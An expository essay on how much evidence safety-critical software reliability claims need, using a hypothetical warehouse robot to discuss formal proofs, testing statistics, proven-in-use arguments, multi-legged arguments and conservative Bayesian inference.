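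In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo developed another way to handle linked beliefs, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% sure that A's pfd is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure that pB is below 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 85% sure that the system's pfd is below 1 in 100 million. That leaves up to 15% doubt that the system's pfd is that low. As in the earlier calculation of the robot's pfd, the doubt may matter much more than the claim.

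A second channel also adds another source of unnecessary stops. In a reactor, these stops may mainly cost money, but the example robot can drop its boxes on someone when it stops suddenly. The company therefore has to count false alarms from both controllers before deciding that the extra one makes the robot safer.

### Checking assumptions during operation

Some of a proof's assumptions are about operating conditions, and they can become false while the machine is running. The brake's contract assumes a load of at most 500 kilograms and a dry floor. The robot could weigh its load before it moves, but it might have to infer whether the floor is dry from how quickly it slows down in ordinary stops.

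In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) verified that a system was safe under two assumptions, then built a monitor for each assumption. Each monitor uses recent sensor readings to estimate the probability that its assumption holds. Ruchkin and colleagues adjusted these estimates using recorded runs and combined them. The simplest method is to multiply them, so estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 give a combined confidence of 0.72.

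Monitors that check a proof's assumptions were tested on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. In one, an underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps, and the hill was sometimes steeper than assumed in the proof. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a 33% chance that one of its fins would get stuck. For each system, one monitor checked whether the position and related conditions were within the verified range, and another checked whether recent readings matched the mathematical model.

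The table shows the chance that each monitor assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to an unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| System | Position monitor | Model monitor | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 2,002 runs | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Underwater vehicle, 194 runs | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The combined confidence predicted safety better than either monitor alone, though only slightly better for the underwater vehicle. It was still off by 11 to 13 percentage points on average. Ruchkin and colleagues also tried to make the monitors more cautious, but in the car, the model monitor became less cautious when its confidence was 90% or more. They suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than to make the final decision about whether a system is safe. The example robot would have good reason to slow down when the monitors' confidence was low, but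 even high confidence could not support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

### Proofs written by AI

Few companies verify their software, mainly because specialists have had to write the proofs by hand. This is changing quickly. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the leading AI models of late 2025 as having crossed a threshold in formal proof. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), researchers gave Claude Code, a general programming tool, statements about programs and let it write the complete proofs. It did better than earlier systems that relied on specialised machinery for finding proofs.

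AI suits this task even if it is unreliable, because a model can propose one proof after another and the proof assistant rejects any that contains a mistake. The robot company could use such a tool to extend its proof from the controller's design to the code. It could also use the tool to update the proof when the program or its specification changes, since such changes can invalidate an existing proof (*ProofCoder*, 2026).

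A proof assistant cannot check whether the company has proved the right property. Suppose a model writes this specification for the controller: "Whenever the controller commands the brake, it does so within 0.05 seconds of a signal." A controller that never commands the brake would satisfy this specification.

AI models often write specifications with this kind of weakness. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested models on real programming tasks, including all 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection. Only 56% of the specifications passed an audit designed to find flaws. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. *LiveFMBench* (2026) also found that models fail to produce correct specifications, often because of subtle errors such as an incomplete condition.

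Verifying a program does not rule out these errors. As *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) explains, a specification may be good enough to verify one program but still allow incorrect ones. IronFleet's human-written specification had the same weakness. The risk is greater when one model writes both the specification and the proof, because a weaker specification is easier to prove. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* therefore recommends taking special care to review and test the specification thoroughly in such cases.

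Fonseca and colleagues' way of testing IronFleet's specification would work here too. The robot company could delete the line that commands the brake and run the verification again. If the altered program still passes, the specification is too weak. But this method can only reveal that the specification leaves out something the program already does, so it would not have exposed the missing requirement to keep the boxes from sliding off.

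## How much testing or field experience does a reliability claim need?

The robot's person detector has neither a history of use nor an exact specification, so the company's confidence in it must come mainly from tests. The detector must miss no more than 7 people in 100,000, so a few hundred successful trials would be very little evidence that it meets that limit.

### The rule for failure-free tests

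Suppose the detector has a pfd of p, and each test is an independent demand, typical of those in the warehouse. The detector passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants to run so many tests that an inadequate detector would be unlikely to pass them all. Engineers often accept a 5% chance of this:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

With p = 0.00007, the company needs about 42,800 demands without a failure. Ten test robots that each met 100 people a day would take about six weeks.

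If the detector fails once during the tests, the company can continue with the same detector, but it needs about 4.74/p demands in total instead of 3/p. The table applies both rules to the whole robot and its parts.

| | Highest pfd allowed | Demands needed with no failure | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole robot | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 47,400 |
| Detector | 0.00007 | 42,800 | 67,800 |
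| Brake unit | 0.00002 | 150,000 | 237,000 |
| Controller | 0.00001 | 300,000 | 474,000 |

The whole robot needs the fewest tests because its failure allowance is the largest. Splitting the claim therefore means each part needs more tests than the whole robot, although some parts are much quicker to test alone. A computer could send the controller 300,000 simulated signals in an afternoon, but a person could not walk in front of the robot that many times in the same period.

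A detector that only just meets its target has a 95% chance of failing at least one of the 42,800 tests. Even a detector ten times better has about a one in four chance of failing at least one. A company that wants to pass on the first attempt therefore needs a detector much better than the target.

### What 95% confidence means

After 42,800 successes, engineers say they have 95% confidence in the detector's pfd. In the classical statistical sense, this means that a detector with a pfd of 0.00007 or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that this detector has a 95% chance of being good enough.

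Suppose only 100 of 1,000 new detectors are good. The good ones have a pfd of 0.000007 and the others 0.00008, slightly worse than the target. About 74 of the good detectors and about 29 of the bad ones would pass all 42,800 tests, so a detector that passed would have only a 72% chance of being good.

The two kinds of confidence are almost equal if an assessor starts by treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This assessor gives nearly all the initial probability to detectors so bad that the tests would expose them. In the example with 1,000 detectors, the bad ones are much harder to tell from the good ones.

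Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, prefer the Bayesian approach, in which an assessor states a belief before the tests and updates it afterwards. It gives the probability of events people care about, such as the system failing next year. They find that the two approaches usually agree to within a factor of ten, unless the assessor starts with very strong beliefs. Good evidence from before the tests can reduce the number of tests required, but the assessor has to justify it.

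### Claims too strong to test

Littlewood and Strigini asked how strong a reliability claim tests could ever support. Civil aircraft rules require fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. They cite a calculation that even a system failing at exactly that rate would have about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

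They considered an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge of a program and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t is then:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without a failure, it must already have run for a billion without one, which is about 114,000 years. An assessor who wants to be 99% sure that a program will run for one more year without a failure needs a record of 99 years without one.

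Better statistics would not remove this limit, because the problem is a lack of evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites Butler and Finelli (1993) for the same point about the very large number of hours required.

Correcting each fault and continuing to test brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report that after 40 failures in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. Tests tend to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and correcting them improves the program less. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the program for a long time afterwards.

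Designers can sometimes add redundancy so that no single component needs such a strong claim. With a second detector, the company could test each one for a pfd of only 1 in 120, which takes about 360 successful demands. But testing whether the two fail together rarely enough would again take 42,800 demands.

### Driverless miles

The same rule applies to miles driven. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used it to estimate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They started from the 2013 United States rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (cited in Salako and Zhao, 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*). Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per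 hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

Driverless cars have now covered about that distance. Waymo, a driverless taxi service, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million up to the end of March. At that rate of about 50 million miles every three months, the fleet probably passed 275 million in July.

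This mileage supports strong claims about serious injuries. Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The published figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. We can be 95% confident that Waymo's rate is below 0.03, about a seventh of the human rate. Crashes causing any injury were 82% less common. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation.

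Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so even with no deaths, Waymo could only just claim a lower rate with 95% confidence. With one death, it would need about 435 million miles to make that claim.

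The comparison also covers only ordinary streets, not motorways, in five areas with little snow. Waymo combines the miles driven by successive versions of its software, so the result describes the service over several years rather than the version on the road today. It assesses each new version separately before release. If a single version drove 50 million miles without a serious injury, that alone would support a rate below 0.06 per million miles, which is less than a third of the human rate.

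Engineers also use road tests for smaller functions, such as automatic emergency braking, which can cause an accident if the car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe an example from ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles whose functions may be inadequate even when nothing is broken. The example sets the target by dividing the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, so that false braking should be no more frequent than those collisions. The target is cautious in one way, since most false braking causes no collision.

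The same method requires impractically long test distances for more automated cars, so Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the driving required. Several were promising, but all had important gaps, and none could fully replace road tests.

### When a component is proven in use

A component that has been on sale for years may already have more hours of operation than any buyer could afford to test. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, and Braband, of Siemens, examine when an engineer can treat these hours as tests. They start from a mathematical result about rare events. If a program has many faults, each of which random conditions seldom trigger, it will fail at a roughly constant average rate. The engineer can then use the 3/p rule with hours in place of demands.

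Schäbe and Braband derive requirements from this that resemble those of Route 2S in IEC 61508. The component must be used under representative conditions and remain unchanged. A unit with a corrected fault usually counts as a different component. The records of failures and use must be complete, and must also show when each unit was out of service or retired.

These are the ordinary requirements for a good statistical sample, but field records often don't meet them. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* lists several reasons. Some units sold may be in storage as spares. A backup may hide a failure, and people who are used to software glitches may restart the device without reporting it.

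Standards also differ in how many hours they require. For a dangerous failure rate of 1 in 10 million hours, IEC 61508 requires 30 million hours without a failure. The car standard, ISO 26262, requires only 12 million because it uses a confidence level of 70% instead of 95%. According to Schäbe and Braband, the railway standard EN 50129 recommends 1 million hours of operation for its two highest levels, along with other evidence, but does not explain the figure. By the 3/p rule, a million hours supports a rate of about 3 failures per million hours, which is only SIL 1 in IEC 61508.

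### The Therac-25

Schäbe and Braband apply the hours requirement to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They ask whether anyone could have called it proven in use on 2 June 1985, the day before the first incident.

Nobody published full records of use, so they estimate how much the 11 machines were used. They assume 20 machine-years of operation in total, with 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day, which makes 100,000 treatments. They suppose that half of these took place before the first incident. They describe this as about 50,000 flawless operating hours and compare it with the 300,000 they say SIL 1 requires.

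They appear to count each treatment as an hour. If the machines ran for eight hours a day, the total would be only 20,000 hours. The requirement of 300,000 hours is also based on the more lenient end of SIL 1, which covers failure rates from one per million hours to one per 100,000 hours. The table in IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, uses the stricter end and gives 3 million hours. Depending on these choices, the record was between 6 and 150 times too short.

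Counting treatments gives a similar result. By the 3/p rule, 50,000 treatments without an overdose support a claim that the overdose rate is no higher than about 1 in 17,000. Six overdoses in the full 100,000 treatments is the same rate. A hospital could therefore have seen a record with no overdoses and still had no good reason to expect fewer than actually occurred.

Conditions can also change without anyone altering the machine. One of the faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and typing that fast took practice. The danger therefore grew as operators became more skilled, so the early record did not represent later use. Schäbe and Braband assumed for their calculation that the record met all their other requirements, but thought it probably did not.

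### Faults that wait for a date

Daniels and Tudor reject this approach for most software. They describe a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Another program adds one to a counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times, then the counter returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer.

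These examples do not contradict the rule if we consider only one copy of each program. A record of 35,040 hours, or four years, supports a claim of less than one failure per about 11,700 hours, and a program that fails once in four years is well below that rate.

The problem is much greater when engineers add together the hours of many copies. A thousand copies would have run for 35 million hours by 28 February 2020, which would seem to support a failure rate below 1 in 11 million hours. But all thousand would fail the next day, because every copy had the same date and so their hours were not independent. Daniels and Tudor make the related point that running a million copies for one hour each tells us little about whether any of them can run for two.

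The robot company can reduce this risk by running some detectors for longer than they will ever run between restarts, and by setting their clocks to unusual dates. It should also spread its tests over the year, because six weeks of summer tests would not reveal detector errors caused by low winter sunlight.

### Tests that resemble one another

Tests can also be too similar in other ways. Suppose the company hires 428 people and has each of them walk in front of the robot 100 times, wearing the same clothes in the same aisle. That makes 42,800 demands, but if the detector always gives the same result for the same person, the company has run only 428 different tests. These support a pfd of about 0.007, a hundred times the detector's allowance.

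Salako and Zhao worked out how much a slight suspicion of such similarity should matter. In their model, a failure on one demand can make failure on the next more likely, so both failures and successes tend to come in runs. They calculated the worst pfd consistent with the tests and a few beliefs that an assessor could defend before testing.

In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% sure that the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.000047. If the assessor instead sees a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the 99% bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

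More successful tests can even reduce confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the robot's detector has a pfd of 1 in 100,000, and sees a 0.5% chance that it is inadequate in a way the tests cannot reveal, perhaps because they are too easy. The remaining 9.5% is the chance that the detector is so bad that the tests would certainly expose it. After 42,800 successes, the assessor should be about 99% sure that the detector is good. After 300,000, this falls to about 90%, because a detector with a pfd of 1 in 100,000 should have failed about three times by then, so a perfect record is some evidence that the tests are flawed.

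Salako and Zhao found two situations in which confidence does not eventually fall like this. The first is when the system might be perfect. A perfect system would also produce a long run of successes, so confidence levels off. The second is when the tests produce a few failures, which shows that they can reveal at least some. Confidence can then keep growing, though only after many more successes.

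These results are worst cases, and an assessor can avoid them with evidence about the tests. The company could choose people, clothing, lighting and positions at random, in the proportions that occur in the warehouse. It could also run a deliberately weakened detector through the same tests to check that its faults show up. Salako and Zhao advise gathering this evidence before testing starts, since a long series of tests may be a waste of time without it.

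### Failures that nobody notices

If the detector misses someone who then steps aside, the company will record an uneventful trip unless somebody is watching. If the company notices only half of all misses, it needs twice as many demands, or 85,600, to support the same claim. If it notices one in ten, it needs 428,000. Ceiling cameras could provide a separate record of who was in the robot's path, as long as they do not miss the same people as the detector.

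False alarms are hard to count for a different reason. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) considers a monitor that can stop a driverless car's planned movement. After the monitor intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct the alternative from recordings and simulations, so their conclusion depends partly on their model.

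### Records without enough detail

Salako and Muhammad mainly examine what happens when a record shows that the monitor failed, but not whether it intervened needlessly or failed to intervene when it should have. They assume that an assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails on no more than about 1 in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a weaker claim.

The missing detail makes no difference as long as there are no failures. Suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that it failed would need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain the lost confidence, while one who takes the type of failure into account could need about 10 trillion, or 1,000 times as many. At ten decisions a second, one car would take more than 30,000 years to make 10 trillion decisions.

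Recording which kind of failure occurred makes the requirement stricter, because one kind may be far rarer than the other in a good monitor. If a good monitor almost never misses a danger, a single miss is strong evidence that the monitor being assessed is not good. A record that lists only "failure" leaves out that evidence. If the assessor has no grounds for saying how rare each kind of failure could be, no number of further successes is enough in the worst case.

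Salako and Muhammad chose these targets for illustration, and no company will collect trillions of decisions to meet them. Their more useful, practical advice is that when a record does not show which kind of failure occurred, the assessor should calculate confidence for each possibility and use the lowest value.

The robot company can apply the same idea to its components. If the robot once fails to stop and its log does not show whether the detector, the controller or the brake was responsible, the cautious course is to count the failure against all three. The detector then needs 67,800 demands instead of 42,800, the controller 474,000 instead of 300,000 and the brake 237,000 instead of 150,000. If the log recorded the time of each signal, command and brake movement, the company could usually identify the part that failed and count the failure against that part alone.

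## How do different grounds combine for a single component?

The robot company's confidence in its stop controller rests on a proof that the design meets its specification and a long run of tests with simulated signals. For the brake, it has the supplier's records and perhaps its own trials. Safety engineers call each line of evidence a leg. How much a second leg adds to confidence depends on whether the same mistake could undermine both.

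### Two legs in British nuclear regulation

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects two legs of evidence for software that protects a nuclear plant, as described in its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). The first leg, "production excellence", concerns how the supplier made the system. The supplier should have followed current standards, managed quality properly and tested every function.

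The second leg is "independent confidence-building". People independent of the supplier check the finished software and review the supplier's tests, using different methods from the supplier's where practicable. They normally start only after the supplier has finished its checks, because evidence about an earlier version might not apply to the final one.

The plant's operator must make up for each weakness in the first leg with work aimed at that weakness. The operator cannot count the same work in both legs. If it analyses the code because the supplier's records are incomplete, any code analysis in the second leg must be sufficiently different, for instance by using another tool. A stronger leg may reduce what ONR expects from the other, but both must be sound.

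Without a robust justification, ONR generally accepts no claim of a pfd lower than about 0.3, or 3 failures in 10 demands. Justifying a lower figure takes the two legs. Even with both, ONR considers 0.0001 the lowest pfd that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based system, though it would consider a case for a lower one if software engineering improves. The robot's controller is allowed a pfd of 0.00001, a tenth of that limit.

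If the independent checks reveal a significant number of faults, the supplier's process may have let others through too, so a list of faults found and fixed could overstate progress. Besides correcting the known faults, the operator must re-examine the process for similar errors, then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system.

### The two legs applied to a temperature sensor

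*Safety Demonstration of a Class 1 Smart Device*, by Guerra, Butler and George, describes a trial of this procedure on a Moore Industries temperature transmitter. Hitachi-GE needed to show ONR that it could justify using such devices in a reactor it had designed.

For the first leg, the manufacturer answered a questionnaire called Emphasis, which has about 400 questions based on IEC 61508, and supplied evidence for its answers. The assessors then spent three days at its premises. They found a limited number of gaps, all of which seemed feasible to address. Guerra and colleagues also give general examples of remedies. If nobody has shown that the tests cover the requirements, the manufacturer must trace each requirement to a test. If the design documents are missing, the plant's operator can analyse the source code to learn what the program does.

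For the second leg, the assessors used their most rigorous methods, including formal proof, on the functions that measure temperature. They relied mainly on tests for auxiliary functions, such as those for changing the settings. This division makes sense only if the auxiliary functions cannot disturb the measurement, so the assessors also analysed whether they could. They chose different tools from the manufacturer's. Their proof of one fairly complex function revealed no problems.

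The trial showed that a manufacturer would cooperate and that the methods worked on a real device. The assessors did not complete every analysis and did not calculate a failure rate. An operator who follows the procedure therefore knows what work to do, but still has to judge how much confidence the two legs justify together.

### How much a second leg adds

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out a simple case in which tests would give 90% confidence in a claim if their assumptions were true, and a proof would give certainty if its own were. Each set of assumptions has a 90% chance of being true. If the assumptions behind the tests or the proof are false, that argument provides no evidence for the claim.

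The tests alone then give 81% confidence (0.9 × 0.9), and the proof alone gives 90%. With both legs, the claim can be false only if the proof's assumptions are false and the tests also let the company down, either because their assumptions are false or because the company was unlucky:

0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.019

The proof and the tests together give 98.1% confidence if the proof's assumptions being false doesn't make the tests' assumptions more likely to be false. At the other extreme, if the tests' assumptions are false whenever the proof's are, the tests add nothing and confidence stays at 90%.

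Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are independent in practice. A company that finds its tests did not resemble real use has reason to wonder whether it also misunderstood the specification. They also cite a study of measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, scientists around the world checked one another's work but still overestimated the accuracy of their figures.

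The results of one leg can also refute the other. If the company claims to have proved that its controller never fails, a single failure in testing shows that the claim is false, and the tests must then support the pfd on their own.

### A model of tests and verification

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied these connections with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain quantities and how they depend on one another. It has six variables:

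| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The system's true pfd |
| Z | Whether the specification is correct |
| O | Whether the oracle, the means of judging each test result, is correct |
| V | Whether the system passes verification against the specification |
| T | Whether any failures appear in the tests |
| C | Whether the assessor accepts the claim, here a pfd below 0.001 |

Both legs depend on Z. If the specification is wrong, verification can only show that the program matches a wrong specification. The oracle is also more likely to be wrong, because the people who judge the test results may share the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assumed that any program passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle misses every failure.

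In one example, a successful verification leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and so do 4,602 tests without a failure. Together they leave 4.5%, which is a large improvement but more than the 1.4% given by multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent.

The 4.5% depends on the unusual assumption that the oracle is more likely to be correct when the specification is wrong (71%) than when it is right (38%). Littlewood and Wright themselves expect the two to be right or wrong together. If we reverse this relationship and keep the oracle's overall chance of being correct at 50%, their formulas give about 9% doubt with both legs, only slightly better than either leg alone.

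### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found that a successful verification can make an assessor less confident. A simpler example shows why. Imagine 10,000 controllers that have passed their tests. In 9,990 of them, the specification is right and the pfd is low enough, but only 100 of these are free of faults. The remaining 10 controllers have a wrong specification and an unacceptable pfd, which the tests missed.

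The company now verifies all of them. A program with even a harmless fault fails verification if the specification is correct, but any program passes if the specification is wrong.

| | Passed the tests | Also passed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Right specification, acceptable pfd | 9,990 | 100 |
| Wrong specification, unacceptable pfd | 10 | 10 |
| Share with an acceptable pfd | 99.9% | 91% |

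A bad controller always passes verification here and a good one rarely does, so a pass lowers confidence in the controller. In Littlewood and Wright's own example, an assessor starts with 80% confidence. Verification alone raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 successful tests alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is 96.7%, so adding verification to the tests increases the doubt almost ninetyfold. The assessor had given the system only about a 1% chance of being perfect, so a pass suggested that the specification was wrong.

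Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real assessors hold such beliefs. Some of the numbers look unrealistic, and the cautious assumptions probably exaggerate the effect. They searched for the opposite case, in which successful tests lower the confidence that verification has raised, and found none. Tests without a failure can never reduce confidence that a system is perfect, because a perfect system would always pass.

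Before paying for a second leg, the robot company should therefore ask how likely a good controller is to pass and how likely a bad one is. It can improve the odds that a controller that passes is good by checking the specification separately, for instance by deleting the brake command to see whether verification fails. Suppose this check exposed 9 of the 10 wrong specifications and half of the good controllers were free of faults. Then 4,995 good controllers and one bad one would pass.

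### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Wright's model needs 12 numbers from the assessor, who may have good grounds for only one or two. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) can combine test results with that little prior information. The assessor states a few beliefs before the tests, and CBI calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea in their work on Sizewell B. We saw that 95% confidence in a pfd of 0.0001 may still leave a 1 in 20 chance of failure on the next demand, because the robot might be one that always fails. But such a robot would fail its first test. After 100 tests without a failure, the worst-case chance falls to about 0.0003, and after 1,000 to about 0.00012. The worst robot that fits the assessor's belief is now one that fails often enough to matter but rarely enough to have passed every test.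 After 1,000 tests, that robot fails about once in 900 demands.

Assessors often want something else: their confidence that the pfd is within a required limit. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed a version of CBI for this purpose. Suppose an assessor is only θ sure that the pfd is at most ε, and the company needs to show that it is at most p, which is larger than ε. The worst case follows in four steps:

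1. A controller with a pfd of x passes n independent tests with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, so a worse controller is less likely to pass.
2. The belief θ covers pfds from 0 to ε. Successful tests support it least if the pfd is exactly ε, so the worst case puts all of θ there. Its weight after the tests is θ(1 − ε)ⁿ.
3. The remaining belief, 1 − θ, covers pfds above ε. It counts against the claim only if the pfd is also above p, and it survives the tests best if the pfd is barely above p. Its weight is therefore (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ.
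4. The assessor's confidence is the first weight divided by the sum of the two.

This gives:

confidence that pfd ≤ p is at least θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the worst case, then, the controller is either only just as good as the assessor hoped or only just too bad to accept.

Suppose the proof and reviews make an assessor 90% sure that the robot's controller meets its allowance of 0.00001. The company first wants to support a weaker claim of 0.0001, which is also ONR's limit. After 10,000 tests without a failure:

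0.9 × 0.9048 / (0.9 × 0.9048 + 0.1 × 0.3679) ≈ 0.957

The assessor can be at least 95.7% confident, and at least 99.3% confident after 30,000 tests. Reaching 95% takes about 8,300 tests, compared with about 30,000 under the rule for tests alone, so the evidence from the proof and reviews removes the need for more than 20,000 tests.

That saving depends on θ:

| Confidence before the tests that pfd ≤ 0.00001 (θ) | Confidence that pfd ≤ 0.0001 after 10,000 tests | After 30,000 tests | Tests needed for 95% |
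|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.7% | 99.3% | 8,300 |
| 75% | 88.1% | 97.8% | 20,500 |
| 50% | 71.1% | 93.7% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 21.5% | 62.3% | 57,100 |
| 1% | 2.4% | 13.1% | 83,800 |

At 50%, the advantage over tests alone disappears. As θ approaches zero, the number of tests needed grows without limit, and at zero no number is enough. The rule for tests alone still gives 95% confidence after 30,000 tests, because classical confidence doesn't depend on how many controllers are bad to begin with. CBI must allow for the possibility that nearly all of them are slightly too bad.

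The company still has to support the claim that the controller meets its actual allowance of 0.00001. For that, the assessor would need a stricter starting belief, such as 90% confidence in a pfd of 0.000001, and ten times as many tests for the same result. A computer can run 100,000 simulated demands quickly, but justifying the starting belief is much harder.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and representative and that the company notices every failure. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends CBI to systems that move to a new setting.

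### Is the prior belief justified?

There may be no good grounds for starting at 90% confidence. Certificates and records of careful work do not translate reliably into failure rates, and a supplier's records may be false. If the assessor should have started at 50%, the justified confidence after 10,000 tests is only 71%, although the calculation gives 95.7%. CBI does not correct this error, because it makes conservative assumptions only about what the assessor has not specified and treats the stated confidence as correct.

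One reply is that CBI requires fewer stated beliefs than the alternatives. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible range of pfds. Bishop and colleagues note that experts find it hard to give even one or two such figures, so a full set is likely to contain beliefs that nobody holds. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) presents CBI as a way to reduce this accidental misuse. A single stated belief is also easier to challenge. A regulator who doubts the 90% can repeat the calculation and find that 10,000 tests support 95% confidence only if θ is at least about 89%.

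The assessor can also choose a belief that the evidence supports more directly. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable saying that a simple, verified program may be perfect than that a complex one has a particular tiny failure rate. If the assessor gives the controller a 90% chance of being perfect, ε becomes zero and 10,000 tests give 96.1% confidence. This is hardly higher than before, but a proof is much better evidence for perfection than for a pfd of 0.00001. The same reasoning would not help with the person detector, because nobody expects it to be perfect.

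A third reply is to claim less at first. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), a new type of aircraft might make 1,000 test flights before certification and hundreds of millions of flights over the type's lifetime. The tests cannot support confidence in all of them, but regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are flying. If there are no failures in that time, those flights provide evidence for the next period, when the fleet is larger.

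The robot company could do the same. Suppose an assessor gives the controller a 90% chance of being perfect and doesn't know how often it would fail if it isn't. After any number of demands without a failure, the assessor can be at least 97% confident that the controller will handle the same number again without failing, and about 93% confident that it will handle ten times as many. The company should therefore expand its fleet gradually. People near the first robots still bear the risk that the assessor was wrong, so there is good reason to start with few robots and supervise them closely.

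These replies make the prior belief easier to examine, but they do not show that it is true. A cautious θ based on a proof and independent checks seems reasonable for the controller. A high θ before testing would be hard to justify for the detector, because it has neither an exact specification nor a history of use.

### Failures and finer beliefs

The formula above covers only failure-free tests and a single prior belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, November 2025) removes both restrictions. An assessor can divide the possible pfds into any number of ranges and state a belief about each. The calculation allows for failures in the tests and gives the lowest probability that the software will handle a chosen number of future demands.

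They compared this with an ordinary Bayesian analysis in which every pfd is equally likely at the start. In that analysis, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99% chance that the next 46 will all succeed. They then kept only the probability that the pfd lies in each of three ranges, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and assumed the worst case within each range. Reaching the same 99% then required 46,861 demands without a failure. With one failure, the number required rose from 9,229 to 52,320. The two methods converge as an assessor specifies more and narrower ranges, so the extra tests are needed because the assessor's beliefs within each range are left unstated.

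If the assessor has stated only one belief, a single failure can reduce the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many tests the controller has passed. Suppose the belief is 90% confidence that the controller's pfd is at most 0.00001. In the worst case, that 90% is entirely the probability that the controller is perfect, which the failure rules out. The other 10% may be the probability that the controller almost always fails, which is then the only possibility left.

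To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence before the tests that the controller is very reliable, even if it is not perfect. For example, the evidence might support some belief that the pfd is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. Confidence can then recover after a failure, but only up to a limit. With an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, no number of later successes can guarantee more than about a 90% chance of handling the next 1,000 demands without failure, because 0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.905.

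The company would correct the fault and might want to start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad point out that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and to assume that the correction did not make the controller more reliable.

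## When does evidence from one setting count in another?

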